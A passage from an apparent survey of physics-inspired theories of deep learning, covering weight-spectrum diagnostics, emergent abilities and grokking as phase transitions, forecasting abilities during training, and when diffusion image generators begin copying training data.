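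Stable rank was the best predictor of overall success on the photos, and about as good as α on the table. But larger matrices naturally have a higher stable rank, and Preen and Smith think it mainly reflected the networks' capacity. They did not make the obvious comparison with how well the number of weights alone predicted success.

The columns for few false alarms matter more in practice, because an attacker who wrongly names many people learns little. In those columns, a smaller α went with more leakage. Preen and Smith had expected the spectrum to indicate overfitting, with networks that generalize well leaking less. If a smaller α marks better generalization, as the theory predicts for values above 2, this result is the opposite of what they expected.

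They also tried to pick out high-risk networks. The log α-norm ranked a random high-risk network as riskier than a random low-risk one 79% of the time on the photos and 70% on the table, where guessing would give 50%. This ranking could help a facility decide which models to attack first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the attack. They did not test their combined predictors on networks that weren't used to fit them, and all the networks were small.

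### An auditor with weights but no data

α is best used to compare networks, or layers, that are otherwise alike. The contest supports this use, since α trended in the right direction whenever depth was fixed. Other researchers have used the exponents to set a separate learning rate for each layer, or to decide how much of each layer to prune (remove to save computation). A layer with a high α has supposedly learned little, so developers should be able to remove more of its weights. These uses need only a rough ordering of the layers within one network, and a developer can check afterwards whether the result is better.

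An auditor can conclude less from the spectra of a single unfamiliar model. An α of 3 is consistent with a good model, but the studies so far give no reliable way to convert it into an accuracy. The evidence also doesn't show that α or α̂ is better than model size or a plain norm for comparing models across architectures. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) suggests that power laws may be unnecessary. It trained predictors on simple statistics of the weights, using a collection of 120,000 convolutional networks, and ranked networks by accuracy with an R² above 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Unlike α, such a predictor must first be trained on many networks of known accuracy.

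Any spectrum also has a mathematical limit, because the eigenvalues show how strongly a layer amplifies signals but not which signals or what the network does with them. Suppose someone shuffles the columns of a good classifier's last weight matrix (and any biases), so that "cat" becomes "truck", "truck" becomes "ship" and so on for every class. Nearly all the classifier's answers are now wrong, but the eigenvalues, α, α̂ and the free energy are all unchanged. For the same reason, a safety auditor can't use the spectrum alone to tell a model that refuses dangerous requests from one that complies with them.

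Anyone who has the weights can usually run the model. Public test questions are easy to find for language and vision models, and a model's results on a few hundred of them would be a better guide to its accuracy than α. The method is more useful where testing is slow, costly or risky, as Martin and Hinrichs say it is in advertising and financial trading, or where the test data are confidential.

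## Sudden new abilities and phase transitions

Developers and regulators would like to predict what the next, larger model will be able to do, which is difficult if abilities appear without warning. Average loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but scores on some tasks stay near zero over several model sizes and then rise steeply.

### Real jumps or harsh scoring?

In 2022 Jason Wei and co-authors called such abilities emergent. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The term comes from physics and complex systems science, and *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) traces it back to Anderson's "More is different". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers.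 A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors replied that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability q, and the answer counts only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, the score is q¹⁰:

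| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An improvement from 80% to 95% per token might look gradual on a graph, but it lifts the score from 11% to 60%.

The same arithmetic makes the addition example look less abrupt. If every answer had four digits and the errors were independent, the three scores would correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% accuracy per digit. The largest model is also 13 times the size of the second largest, with none in between, so the raw scores can't show how sudden the change was.

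Partial credit can mislead too. One of Schaeffer's measures averages the errors in each digit, so 22 and 11 get the same score when the right answer is 21, although 22 is much closer. Lubana and colleagues use this example to argue that a smooth measure is informative only if it respects the structure of the task.

Some jumps also remain under smoother scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer and still found jumps on two standard tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. They add that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice; a program with one wrong token, for example, may not run.

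The dispute is not settled. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) allows that jumps can be either artefacts of scoring or real breaks tied to the loss, and a textbook-style account from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still presents Wei's claim and Schaeffer's reply side by side. Each jump therefore has to be checked separately. Where Schaeffer's explanation applies, forecasters can extrapolate the smooth accuracy per token and calculate the steep curve from it.

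### Emergence as a simpler description

David Krakauer and colleagues say that neither surprise nor suddenness is enough for emergence. They require a coarse-graining, a shorter, higher-level description that still predicts what the system will do, as pressure does for the air in a tyre. This doesn't require any abrupt change. McKenzie says that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary for emergence.

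By this standard, test scores alone cannot show that a language model has an emergent ability. Researchers have to look inside the network and find a small number of variables that explain its behaviour without the individual weights. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a program may work only once its last part is in place, so its performance can jump without any emergence.

They also doubt the comparison with water or magnets. Temperature is a single number, but the "scale" of a language model includes both its weights and an enormous body of text. That text already contains much of what the model learns, whereas heat contains no information about how to arrange a magnet.

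One of Krakauer and colleagues' candidates for emergence is a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, which would be a simpler description of the game so far. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this candidate, because a later study suggested that the network used a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the representation caused its choice of moves.

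This test is a good way to decide what to call "emergence", but it doesn't predict when an ability will appear. A dangerous ability would matter just as much if it came from many special rules that offered little insight. A theory that forecasts an ability has to identify what the network is learning and calculate how much of it the ability requires.

### When enough links join up

Lubana and colleagues tried to do this with percolation, a standard topic in network science. If someone adds links at random between many points, the points form only small clusters at first. Past a threshold, one cluster suddenly starts to include a sizeable share of all the points.

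The team trained a small transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words go together. For example, the rules allow a man to walk but not a telephone. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Each entity was linked to only some of the properties in its class, so the model had to infer the rest.

If the model has learned that men walk, lawyers walk and men can be stoic, it could guess that lawyers can be stoic too. On a graph of entities and properties, this guess follows a path from "lawyer" to "walk" to "man" to "stoic". Such guesses become possible across a whole class once most of the class's members belong to one connected cluster.

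The threshold follows from counting. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties, and p the fraction of possible links that the model has learned. Each entity has about pK links to properties, and each property has about pE links back to entities. Two steps from one entity therefore lead to about

pK × pE = p²EK

entities. If this number is below 1, chains of links soon die out. If it is above 1, they keep spreading. The threshold is

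p_c = 1/√(EK),

which amounts to √(EK) links. A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties needs about 400 links, or 0.25% of its 162,000 possible pairs. Just above the threshold, the largest cluster grows in proportion to p − p_c, so the theory predicts a sharp bend in the learning curve rather than a vertical jump.

It also predicts that the bend should come later when there are more properties. With the number of entities fixed, four times as many properties require twice as many links, so the model should need twice as much training if it learns links at a steady rate.

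The transformer learned the grammar within about 100 training steps, the rules for subjects, verbs and objects at around 1,000, and the rules for descriptive properties at around 10,000. This last transition came later when the team increased the number of descriptive properties, K. The curves for different values of K lined up when the team divided the number of training steps by √K, as the theory requires.

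The result differed for unscrambling sentences, a task on which large language models also show jumps. The transition moved as K^1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times as much training. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this but suspect that unscrambling also depends on other things the model has to learn.

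The predicted number of links may be far too low as well. The team estimates that a model that had only memorized the pairs shown by about step 10,000 would score 15% to 20% on descriptive properties, compared with 10% for guessing. This suggests that the model had already seen several per cent of the valid pairs, many times the threshold of 0.25%. The model probably has to see a pair many times before the link counts as learned, and the theory doesn't specify how many.

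The √K rule counts as an independent calculation because its exponent is a standard result of network theory. It is not an advance prediction, because the team had already seen the delay and tested the theory by replotting the same runs. It would meet even Krakauer's narrow definition of complex systems science, because it concerns how a network learns the structure of its data.

### Grokking as a phase transition

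Physicists have made more detailed calculations for grokking, which Alethea Power and co-authors described in 2022. Power's team trained small networks on tasks such as clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The networks soon memorized the training examples but did badly on new ones until, after much more training, they suddenly learned to generalize.

Grokking differs from the jumps Wei studied. Lubana and colleagues point out that language models usually see each example about once, so there is no long period of training after they have memorized the examples.

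In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) calculated what the weights look like after very long training with added noise, when their statistics have stopped changing. The set-up is again a student network and a teacher, whose answers here combine a simple linear rule with a harder cubic one. For each neuron in the student, let Φ measure how closely its weights match the teacher's direction. The probability of a given match is roughly

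P(Φ) ∝ e^(−d·S(Φ)),

where d is the number of inputs and S is a function that the theory supplies. When d is large, nearly all neurons end up where S is lowest.

At first, the lowest point is at Φ = 0, where neurons are not aligned with the teacher's direction. With more data or less noise, two other low points form near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1. Once these are as low as the one at zero, some neurons move there and specialize in the teacher's rule. This reduces the remaining error, which weakens the pressure on other neurons to specialize. Specialized and unspecialized neurons can therefore coexist, as droplets and vapour do while steam condenses. Physicists call this a first-order transition because the new state is already distinct from the old one when it appears.

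The theory gives the transition point in terms of a single combination of settings,

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, N the number of hidden neurons and σ² the noise. The last quantity, σ_a², sets the size of the output weights, which would each have a variance of σ_a²/N if there were no data. For the teacher in the experiment, the critical value is about 30.2. The smallest networks had n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and σ_a² = 8/700, so u = 0.98/σ⁴. This reaches 30.2 when the noise is about 0.18.

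Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, and the harder part of the rule began to appear at a noise level of about 0.18. The change became sharper as they scaled up the networks and the data together, as a true phase transition should. The distribution of the weights also matched the calculation increasingly well.

However, the theory leaves out the delay and the gap between performance on training data and on new data, the two features that make grokking surprising. It describes the end of training, so it can't predict how long the delay will be, and one of its approximations removes the gap. Rubin and colleagues reply that adding data often has a similar effect to training for longer, and that their theory captures the underlying change in what the neurons represent. Their reply is plausible, but the theory still doesn't predict when in training that change will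 happen.

They also applied the theory to clock arithmetic, using an unusual penalty on the weights that made the equations easier to solve. They compared the predicted weights with Andrey Gromov's earlier experiments instead of training new networks. They made an independent calculation of the transition in the student–teacher networks, but the theory does not cover when grokking occurs.

### Shakespeare, one letter at a time

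In a much simpler study, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (November 2025), Hong and Hong claimed to have found a phase transition in a language model. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare letter by letter. They repeated the run five times and reported a transition after 230 to 250 passes through the data. At about that point, the average length of correct words rose from 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell.

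Hong and Hong's main evidence was statistical. They divided the model's output into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and, for each type, divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio, the index of dispersion, is 1 for rare, independent events. For correct words it started near 1 and fell during training, while for incorrect words it started low and rose towards 1. They interpreted this "flip" as a reorganization of the model.

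The flip doesn't require any reorganization. Every window contains exactly 21 words, so if each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p). The ratio is then

1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect words.

When 5% of words are correct, the ratios are 0.95 and 0.05. When 90% are correct, they are 0.10 and 0.90. The flip therefore appears whenever a model improves from mostly wrong to mostly right, however gradually. Hong and Hong also measured how far the whole distribution of counts was from the one expected for rare events, and this would change with p in much the same way. It adds little independent evidence. (This criticism follows from their method and is not one they discuss.)

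The changes in word length and misspellings still suggest that the model improved quickly around that time. Hong and Hong leave testing whether the change gets sharper in larger models to future work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a more demanding project, in which theorists would calculate the threshold and how quickly the transition narrows with size, then look for the same exponent in small transformers.

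### Forecasting an ability in a larger model

None of these theories has predicted a specific ability in a large language model before the model was trained. Snell and colleagues came closer with a statistical method. They fine-tuned small models, training them further on examples of one task, and found that the jump in performance then appeared in weaker models than it did without fine-tuning. With more examples, it appeared in even weaker models.

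They described each model by its loss L and fitted

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0),

where B is the score from guessing, A is the rate of improvement and E is the loss at which the ability appears. They then fitted a curve for how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, and extended it back to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a larger model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

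On four standard tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. In the best cases, the small models had used only a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear. All four abilities had already appeared in public models, so this was a test on held-back data rather than a forecast of something unknown. A fourfold gap in computation is modest, because successive generations of large models have often differed by more. According to Snell and colleagues, forecasts are much easier once existing models score above chance.

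A still simpler rule works for induction heads, small mechanisms inside transformers that help them continue repeated patterns. If "Ms Okafor" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "Ms" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely. These heads tend to form abruptly, early in training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps before they form is about

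e^13.26/(B^0.37 C^0.62),

where B is the number of text passages in each batch and C is their length in tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by about 23%. The size of the model made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights.

Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986. The constants came from a regression on observed runs, so this result is less impressive than an equally accurate forecast of new runs. The rule requires no physics, and a developer could still use it before training starts.

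### Warning signs during training

In other complex systems, researchers look for critical slowing down. As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose each disturbance shrinks by a factor a per step while new random ones of variance s² keep arriving. The variance of the system is then

s²/(1 − a²).

If a rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the variance increases from 1.3s² to 10.3s², and successive measurements become more alike. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026), a paper on electricity networks, lists ecosystems, the climate and epileptic seizures among the systems in which researchers have studied this signal.

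Critical slowing down may not give warning of grokking. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) says that first-order transitions have no such warning signs, and Rubin and colleagues describe grokking as first-order. This is probably too general, because a system that stays in its old state until that state becomes unstable should still slow down. But if random noise pushes the system into the new state earlier, there may be no warning. It is unclear whether critical slowing down occurs before large language models gain new abilities.

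Recent studies of grokking have tried other signals. The overall size of the weights often falls when a network groks, but *ILDR* (2026) notes that this usually happens at or after the transition, which is too late for a warning. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested an alarm on 5 new runs that grokked and 12 that didn't, and found that how much warning it gave depended on the chosen threshold.

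Signals like these can seem much more reliable than they are. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied 466 grokking runs and found a signal that seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. The signal failed on new runs, where it raised false alarms and mostly detected changes the experimenter had made to training.

Howe had more success with induction heads. They depend on a simpler mechanism, the previous-token head, which attends to the word just before the current one. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting points. The time at which this head formed predicted when each network would learn to copy repeated sequences, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a typical warning of 975 steps. A rule based on the loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change as it was happening.

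Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new networks. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability, so a fixed delay couldn't work in general. A revised rule predicts that the ability will appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the training step of the alarm. If the alarm came at step 5,000, the ability should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. This rule was right in all 5 new runs.

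Howe published dated records of each rule before running its test, so these are unusually well-documented advance predictions. They are also narrow. In a language where previous-token heads were useful for something else, the original alarm went off in all 10 networks that could never learn to copy. Howe fixed this by also requiring early signs of the ability itself.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, offers a physical theory of the same kind of event. In physics, nucleation is the chance formation of a droplet or crystal large enough to keep growing. Dong treats a new ability as a mechanism whose last K missing parts must fall into place together, at a rate proportional to

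e^(−βK).

In real language models, estimates of β range from about 0.23 to about 1.0, depending on the mechanism and the method of measurement, so each additional missing part multiplies the wait by about 1.3 to 2.7. In one artificial task, β is 1.75, and each additional missing part multiplies the wait by nearly six. The theory doesn't give a value for β, so researchers have to measure it for each kind of system.

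Dong fitted the constants of a forecasting rule to five Pythia models, then tested the rule on six other models without changing the constants. The rule used an earlier mechanism to predict when an ability would appear, with a median error of 5%. Replacing that mechanism with randomly chosen attention heads raised the error to 42.5%, no better than guessing. This is good evidence for the rule, although the models had at most 1.4 billion weights and had already finished training. The evidence for nucleation is weaker because the physical derivation needs an unproved assumption about the noise in training, and results from learning theory give the same exponential scaling for the artificial tasks without that assumption.

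Scaling up the experiment would not be enough to make such alarms usable on the largest models. Most abilities that worry safety researchers have no known precursor, so developers have nothing specific to monitor. A company that trains one very large model also has no comparison runs in which the ability can't form, so it can't measure the rate of false alarms. Howe suggests building a collection of such runs by removing the training data an ability needs or by changing the network so that the ability can't develop.

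## When image generators start to copy their training data

An image generator may make new pictures early in training and later start to reproduce pictures from its training data. Developers would rather prevent this because it can expose private photos or infringe copyright.

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a computer adds random noise to images and a network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Surya Ganguli and co-authors introduced the method in 2015, drawing on the physics of systems out of equilibrium. Physics therefore helped to invent these models as well as to explain them.

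### Why a perfect fit produces copies

Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe an ideal denoiser in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. It calculates how likely each training image is to be the one under the noise, then moves the noisy image towards the average of the training images, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose the training data are two one-pixel images with values 1 and −1, and the current value is 0.2. If the noise has variance 1, the image at 1 has a probability of 60%. If the variance is 0.05, that probability is 99.97%. Moving closer to a training image raises its probability, which strengthens the pull towards it, so the process ends on a training image.

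A diffusion model that fully minimized its training loss would therefore only copy its training data, so a model has to fit that data imperfectly to produce anything new. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) contrasts this with double descent, where a perfect fit can be harmless.

### When an image commits to a class

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, assumed that the model fits its training data perfectly and calculated how it turns noise into a copy of a training image. The amount of noise depends on a time t. At time t, the original image has been scaled by e^(−t) and noise of variance 1 − e^(−2t) has been added. Generation runs backwards, from large t to zero.

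At the first of two moments, which they call speciation, the image commits to a class, such as pandas or seashores. Let Λ be the variance of the training images along the direction in which they differ most. Noising shrinks this variance to Λe^(−2t), and the classes become distinguishable when it is about as large as the noise, which is close to 1. This gives

t_S = ½ ln Λ.

For handwritten digits, Λ is 7.66 and t_S is 1.02, the time at which the image has 36% of its full strength. For a set of larger scene photos, Λ is 60.5 and t_S is 2.05, so the class is settled earlier in generation.

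To test the formula, the team trained networks on five image sets with two classes each. They paused generation at various times, cloned the half-finished image and continued each clone with different random noise. Clones made long before speciation ended in the same class about half the time, while those made long after it nearly always did. When the team plotted how often the classes matched against time divided by t_S, the curves for the five sets looked very similar. The formula gives only a rough time scale for speciation, because the team chose the threshold of 1 by convention.

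Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, studied what remains of an image when its class changes. They added noise to 10,000 ImageNet photos, let a trained model remove it, and compared the results with the originals. A little noise changed only details. At about the middle of the noising process, the class changed abruptly, but the new image often kept parts of the old one. In one case, the armrests of a sofa took the shape of a car's headlights.

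Their explanation treats an image as a tree, like the hierarchical models of language discussed earlier. A class consists of large features, which consist of smaller ones, and so on. Suppose each feature has s parts, and p is the probability of identifying a part correctly despite the noise. The probability for the feature one level up is approximately

p_next = [pˢ + fq(1 − pˢ)] / [pˢ + f(1 − pˢ)],

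where f is the fraction of possible combinations of parts that ever occur, and q is the chance that a wrong combination still stands for the right feature. A small f helps because most errors produce impossible combinations, which the denoiser can rule out.

In one example, s is 2, f is 0.25, q is about 0.027 and the tree has ten levels. If p is 35% at the bottom, repeating the formula gives a 97% chance of recovering the class. If p is 25%, the chance is only 3%, no better than guessing among 32 classes. So a small change in noise can switch the class while barely affecting the details. The theory matched artificial data of this kind very closely, but matched real photos only in the general shape of the curves.

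*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports another sign of a phase transition in generated images. Changes became correlated across the whole image near the point where its class changed, at 60% to 70% of the full noising time, much as the correlation length grows in a magnet near its critical point. According to *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), simpler theories without a hierarchy, including Biroli's, don't predict this growth in correlation length.

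### When it collapses onto one example

The second moment in Biroli and colleagues' theory is collapse, after which the image can only end as one particular training example. At low noise, the noisy versions of each training image form a separate cloud. These clouds grow as noise increases, and collapse happens at the noise level where their total volume equals the volume filled by the noisy versions of all possible images of that kind. The calculation comes from a model of glass, in which a liquid gets trapped in one of many disordered arrangements.

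For data in bell-shaped clusters, with n examples of d numbers each and a variance of σ² within each cluster, the collapse time is

t_C = ½ ln[1 + σ²/(n^(2/d) − 1)].

If d is 100 and σ² is 1, t_C is 1.02 with a thousand training examples and 0.71 with a million. A thousand times more data therefore delays the collapse only a little, and preventing it would take a dataset whose size grows exponentially with d.

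The team tested the general volume rule on networks trained with only 200 or 2,000 images, because the networks could not fit larger sets closely enough. For each generated image, they recorded when its nearest training image last changed. The average of these times closely matched the calculated collapse time. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) extended the speciation and collapse rules to data made of separate symbols and found that the rules also captured the behaviour of real data.

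Practical models avoid copying with far less data than this theory requires, so something must keep their fit imperfect.

### Why copying starts late in training

Much the same team proposed that the answer is training time. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 1 to 16 million weights on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photos of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

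In the network with 4 million weights, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,000 images, a developer could stop anywhere between steps 100,000 and 300,000 and get good images without copies. With 10,000 images, copying would not start until step 3 million, so ten times more data makes this window about 14 times longer. With fewer than about 330 images, there would be no window. Doubling the network's width halved both the number of steps needed for good images and the number before copying began.

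Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same proportional delay. They explain it by the shape of the function a network must learn to fit its training data perfectly. At low noise, this function has a separate small feature around each training image. With P images, each feature carries 1/P of the total weight, and gradient descent learns it at a rate proportional to that weight. What faces have in common isn't diluted as P grows, so the time needed to learn it stays the same.

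Favero and colleagues proved a version of this for models with frozen features. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the two timescales for a network with a random first layer, using the random matrix theory that also explains double descent. The idea resembles Advani and Saxe's result that early stopping leaves the slowest, noisiest directions unlearned.

Later experiments mostly confirmed the law. Marion and Wu tested it on photos, and *The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) tested it on puzzles made of 36 black or white squares.

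| Study | Weights | Training data | Start of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnaire and colleagues | 1 to 16 million | 128 to 32,768 faces | Proportional to dataset size |
| Favero and colleagues | about 500 million | 2,048 to 16,384 photos | Approximately proportional |
| Favero and colleagues | about 165 million | 64 to 1,024 text passages | Proportional |
| Marion and Wu | 3 to 201 million | 2,048 to 16,384 photos | Proportional |
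| Wang and colleagues | not compared by weight count | Puzzles | Dataset size to the power 1.14 |

With an exponent of 1.14, ten times more data delays copying by a factor of about 14 instead of 10.

The studies disagree about whether the start of copying depends on the number of training steps or on how often each image is repeated. Bonnaire and colleagues trained some networks on every image at every step, so after a given number of steps, each image had been used equally often regardless of how many images there were. Copying still started later with more images. Favero and colleagues also found that batch size made almost no difference. But Marion and Wu found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before copying, which suggests that repetition does matter. Differences in networks and training algorithms may explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, it isn't safe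 to assume that a stopping time measured at one batch size applies at another.

A network can also start copying before it learns the rule, which leaves no safe window for stopping training. In Wang and colleagues' puzzles, each group of squares had to contain an even number of black ones. The networks needed about 1,000 steps to learn the rule for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four, while copying started at about the same time for all of them. For groups of six, the networks started copying before they learned the rule if they had 2,048 examples or fewer, but learned it first with larger sets. For groups of nine or more, they never learned the rule within a million steps. Stopping early would have prevented copies in those cases, but the output would have been wrong.

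### Mosaics of training images

Kamb and Ganguli explain what some image generators produce before they start to copy. A convolutional network without attention computes each pixel from a limited neighbourhood and applies the same filters everywhere. They calculated the best possible denoiser under these two limits. It estimates separately for each patch which training images the patch came from, so different parts of an image can come from different training images. It can make an enormous number of black-and-white patterns from one all-black and one all-white training image.

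This denoiser needs no training, but Kamb and Ganguli adjusted its patch size over time to match trained networks. Given the same starting noise, it closely reproduced the individual images those networks made. For the best-matching network on each of four simple datasets, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

It also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture can't be coordinated. The median r² fell to 0.77 for a network with attention, which connects distant parts, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser, which only copies training images.

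Locality can't be the only protection against copying. Favero and colleagues' image networks had attention, and those with the smaller training sets produced only copies by the end of training.

### Copies from large commercial models

Stable Diffusion, a widely used model that makes images from text, learned from about two billion images. At 300 steps per image, copying would start after 600 billion steps, far more than anyone would run. Yet Bonnaire and colleagues cite experiments in which Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E reproduced a noticeable share of their training images. The proportional law therefore does not hold for every image, even if it describes the average well.

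Copying probably has other causes too. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) reviews work that links it to very specific captions, particular trigger words, and attention that concentrates on a few words of the prompt. The theory of dataset size includes none of these.

Duplicates could matter too. If an image appears 1,000 times in a set of a million, it carries 1,000 times the usual weight, so by Favero and colleagues' argument the model should start to copy it about as early as in a set of 1,000 images. (This is an inference from their formula.)

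Favero and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, further on 8,192 captioned images and report the same pattern of delayed copying. This shows what can happen when someone adapts a finished model to a small collection, but not what happened during the original training on billions of images. Marion and Wu regard the absence of widespread copying in large models as largely explained, but call the extrapolation to most practical models a conjecture.

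### How good were the predictions?

The speciation and collapse times are independent calculations because the team computed them from the data, already knowing that diffusion models can copy training images. Kamb and Ganguli's images are also independent calculations, apart from the fitted patch size. Matching individual pictures is a much harder test than matching an average. The tree theory is an after-the-fact explanation for real photos, where it reproduces the pattern but not the numbers.

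Theory implies that the number of training steps before copying starts is proportional to the number of training images, but Bonnaire and colleagues had to measure the rate, 300 steps per image. Marion and Wu sketched the curves they expected before running their own experiments, so the law comes close to an advance prediction in their case, although they published the sketch and the results together.

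In another part of the same sketch, the researchers had expected image quality to improve until copying began and then get worse. Instead, it improved, got worse and improved again, even when they measured it against unseen photos. They have no explanation for this and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet.

Physicists did much of this work with tools developed to study glasses and magnets, so statistical physics more clearly deserves credit here than it does for µP. Most of the work would probably also count as complex systems science under Krakauer's definition.

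### Setting a stopping time

A developer with private data could train on a few small subsets, measure how many steps per image it takes before the model starts copying, and scale the result up to the full dataset. The small runs should use the same network, learning rate and batch size as the final run. This method gives a specific step at which to stop training, whereas the spectral measures of privacy leakage could at best rank models by risk.

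The best early signal of copying is the point where the loss on unseen images separates from the loss on training images. Bonnaire and colleagues found that this happens some time before the first copies appear. An attacker may be able to use the gap to work out who was in the training data, so waiting for visible copies could mean acting too late. Standard image-quality scores are a poor substitute, because Marion and Wu got almost the same scores whether they compared generated images with the training set or with unseen images.

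These experiments used much less data than a commercial generator, but a hospital might well have only a few thousand scans. Early stopping suits a dataset that small, provided that someone removes duplicates and still searches the output for copies of individual patients' scans. It can also reduce the risk of copying whole copyrighted images, but the model may still assemble its pictures from small pieces of other people's work.

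## Network science inside and between models

Researchers have used network science to design the wiring inside neural networks and to predict what happens when many language models interact. They have also used it for the percolation thresholds discussed under sudden abilities.

### Small worlds and hubs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links. Its average path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. Its clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of a node are linked to each other. For example, a node with four neighbours has six pairs of neighbours, so if three of those pairs are linked, the node's clustering is 0.5.

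A small-world graph combines high clustering with short paths. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz built such graphs by starting with a ring of nodes, each linked only to its nearest neighbours, and rewiring some of the links at random. A few random links shorten the paths across the ring but leave most local clusters intact. *Deep Connectomics Networks* (2019) lists power grids, protein interactions and the nervous system of a small worm among the real examples.

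In a scale-free graph, the kind with a few heavily linked hubs, the share of nodes with d links falls roughly as d^(−γ), with γ usually between 2 and 3. If γ is 2.5, nodes with 20 links are about 18% as common as nodes with 10.

Brains are sparsely wired, and neuroscientists have reported both patterns in them. Some researchers therefore expected similar wiring to help artificial networks. Short paths should carry information between distant neurons in few steps, and sparse layers need far fewer weights than dense ones.

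### Sparse training that ends in hubs

*Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity* (Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues, 2017) proposed sparse evolutionary training. The method starts with about ε(n + m) random links between two layers of n and m neurons. With 1,000 neurons in each layer and ε = 20, that makes 40,000 links, compared with a million between fully connected layers. After each pass through the data, the program deletes the 30% of links whose weights are closest to zero and adds the same number of new links at random.

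In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, the team replaced only the fully connected layers at the end of a convolutional network. The best accuracy was 87.5% with the usual dense layers, 88.3% with sparse random links that stayed fixed, and 90.0% with sparse links that the program kept replacing. The sparse versions had about 4% as many connections as the dense one. Sparsity alone therefore accounted for 0.8 points of the gain, and rewiring for the other 1.7.

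The team had expected the wiring to become scale-free, and reported that it did in 70 of 99 runs with restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of two-layer network. But their test was weak, because they counted a run as scale-free if they could reject the hypothesis that its links had no relation to a power law. Many other distributions in which hubs are rare would presumably pass too.

There is also little evidence that the hubs improved performance. Some of the same researchers had earlier designed a network with a fixed scale-free layout, and sparse evolutionary training beat it on 10 of 11 datasets. In networks trained on handwritten digits, input neurons for the middle of the image, where the digits are, gained links, while those for the edges lost nearly all of theirs. This suggests that hubs result from learning which inputs matter.

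### Choosing a wiring diagram

Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, used standard recipes from network science to wire whole networks. Each node was a small convolution, and each link carried its output to another node. They trained the networks on ImageNet and compared them with hand-designed networks that needed about as much computation:

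| Network | Accuracy, smaller version | Accuracy, larger version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.1% | 78.8% |
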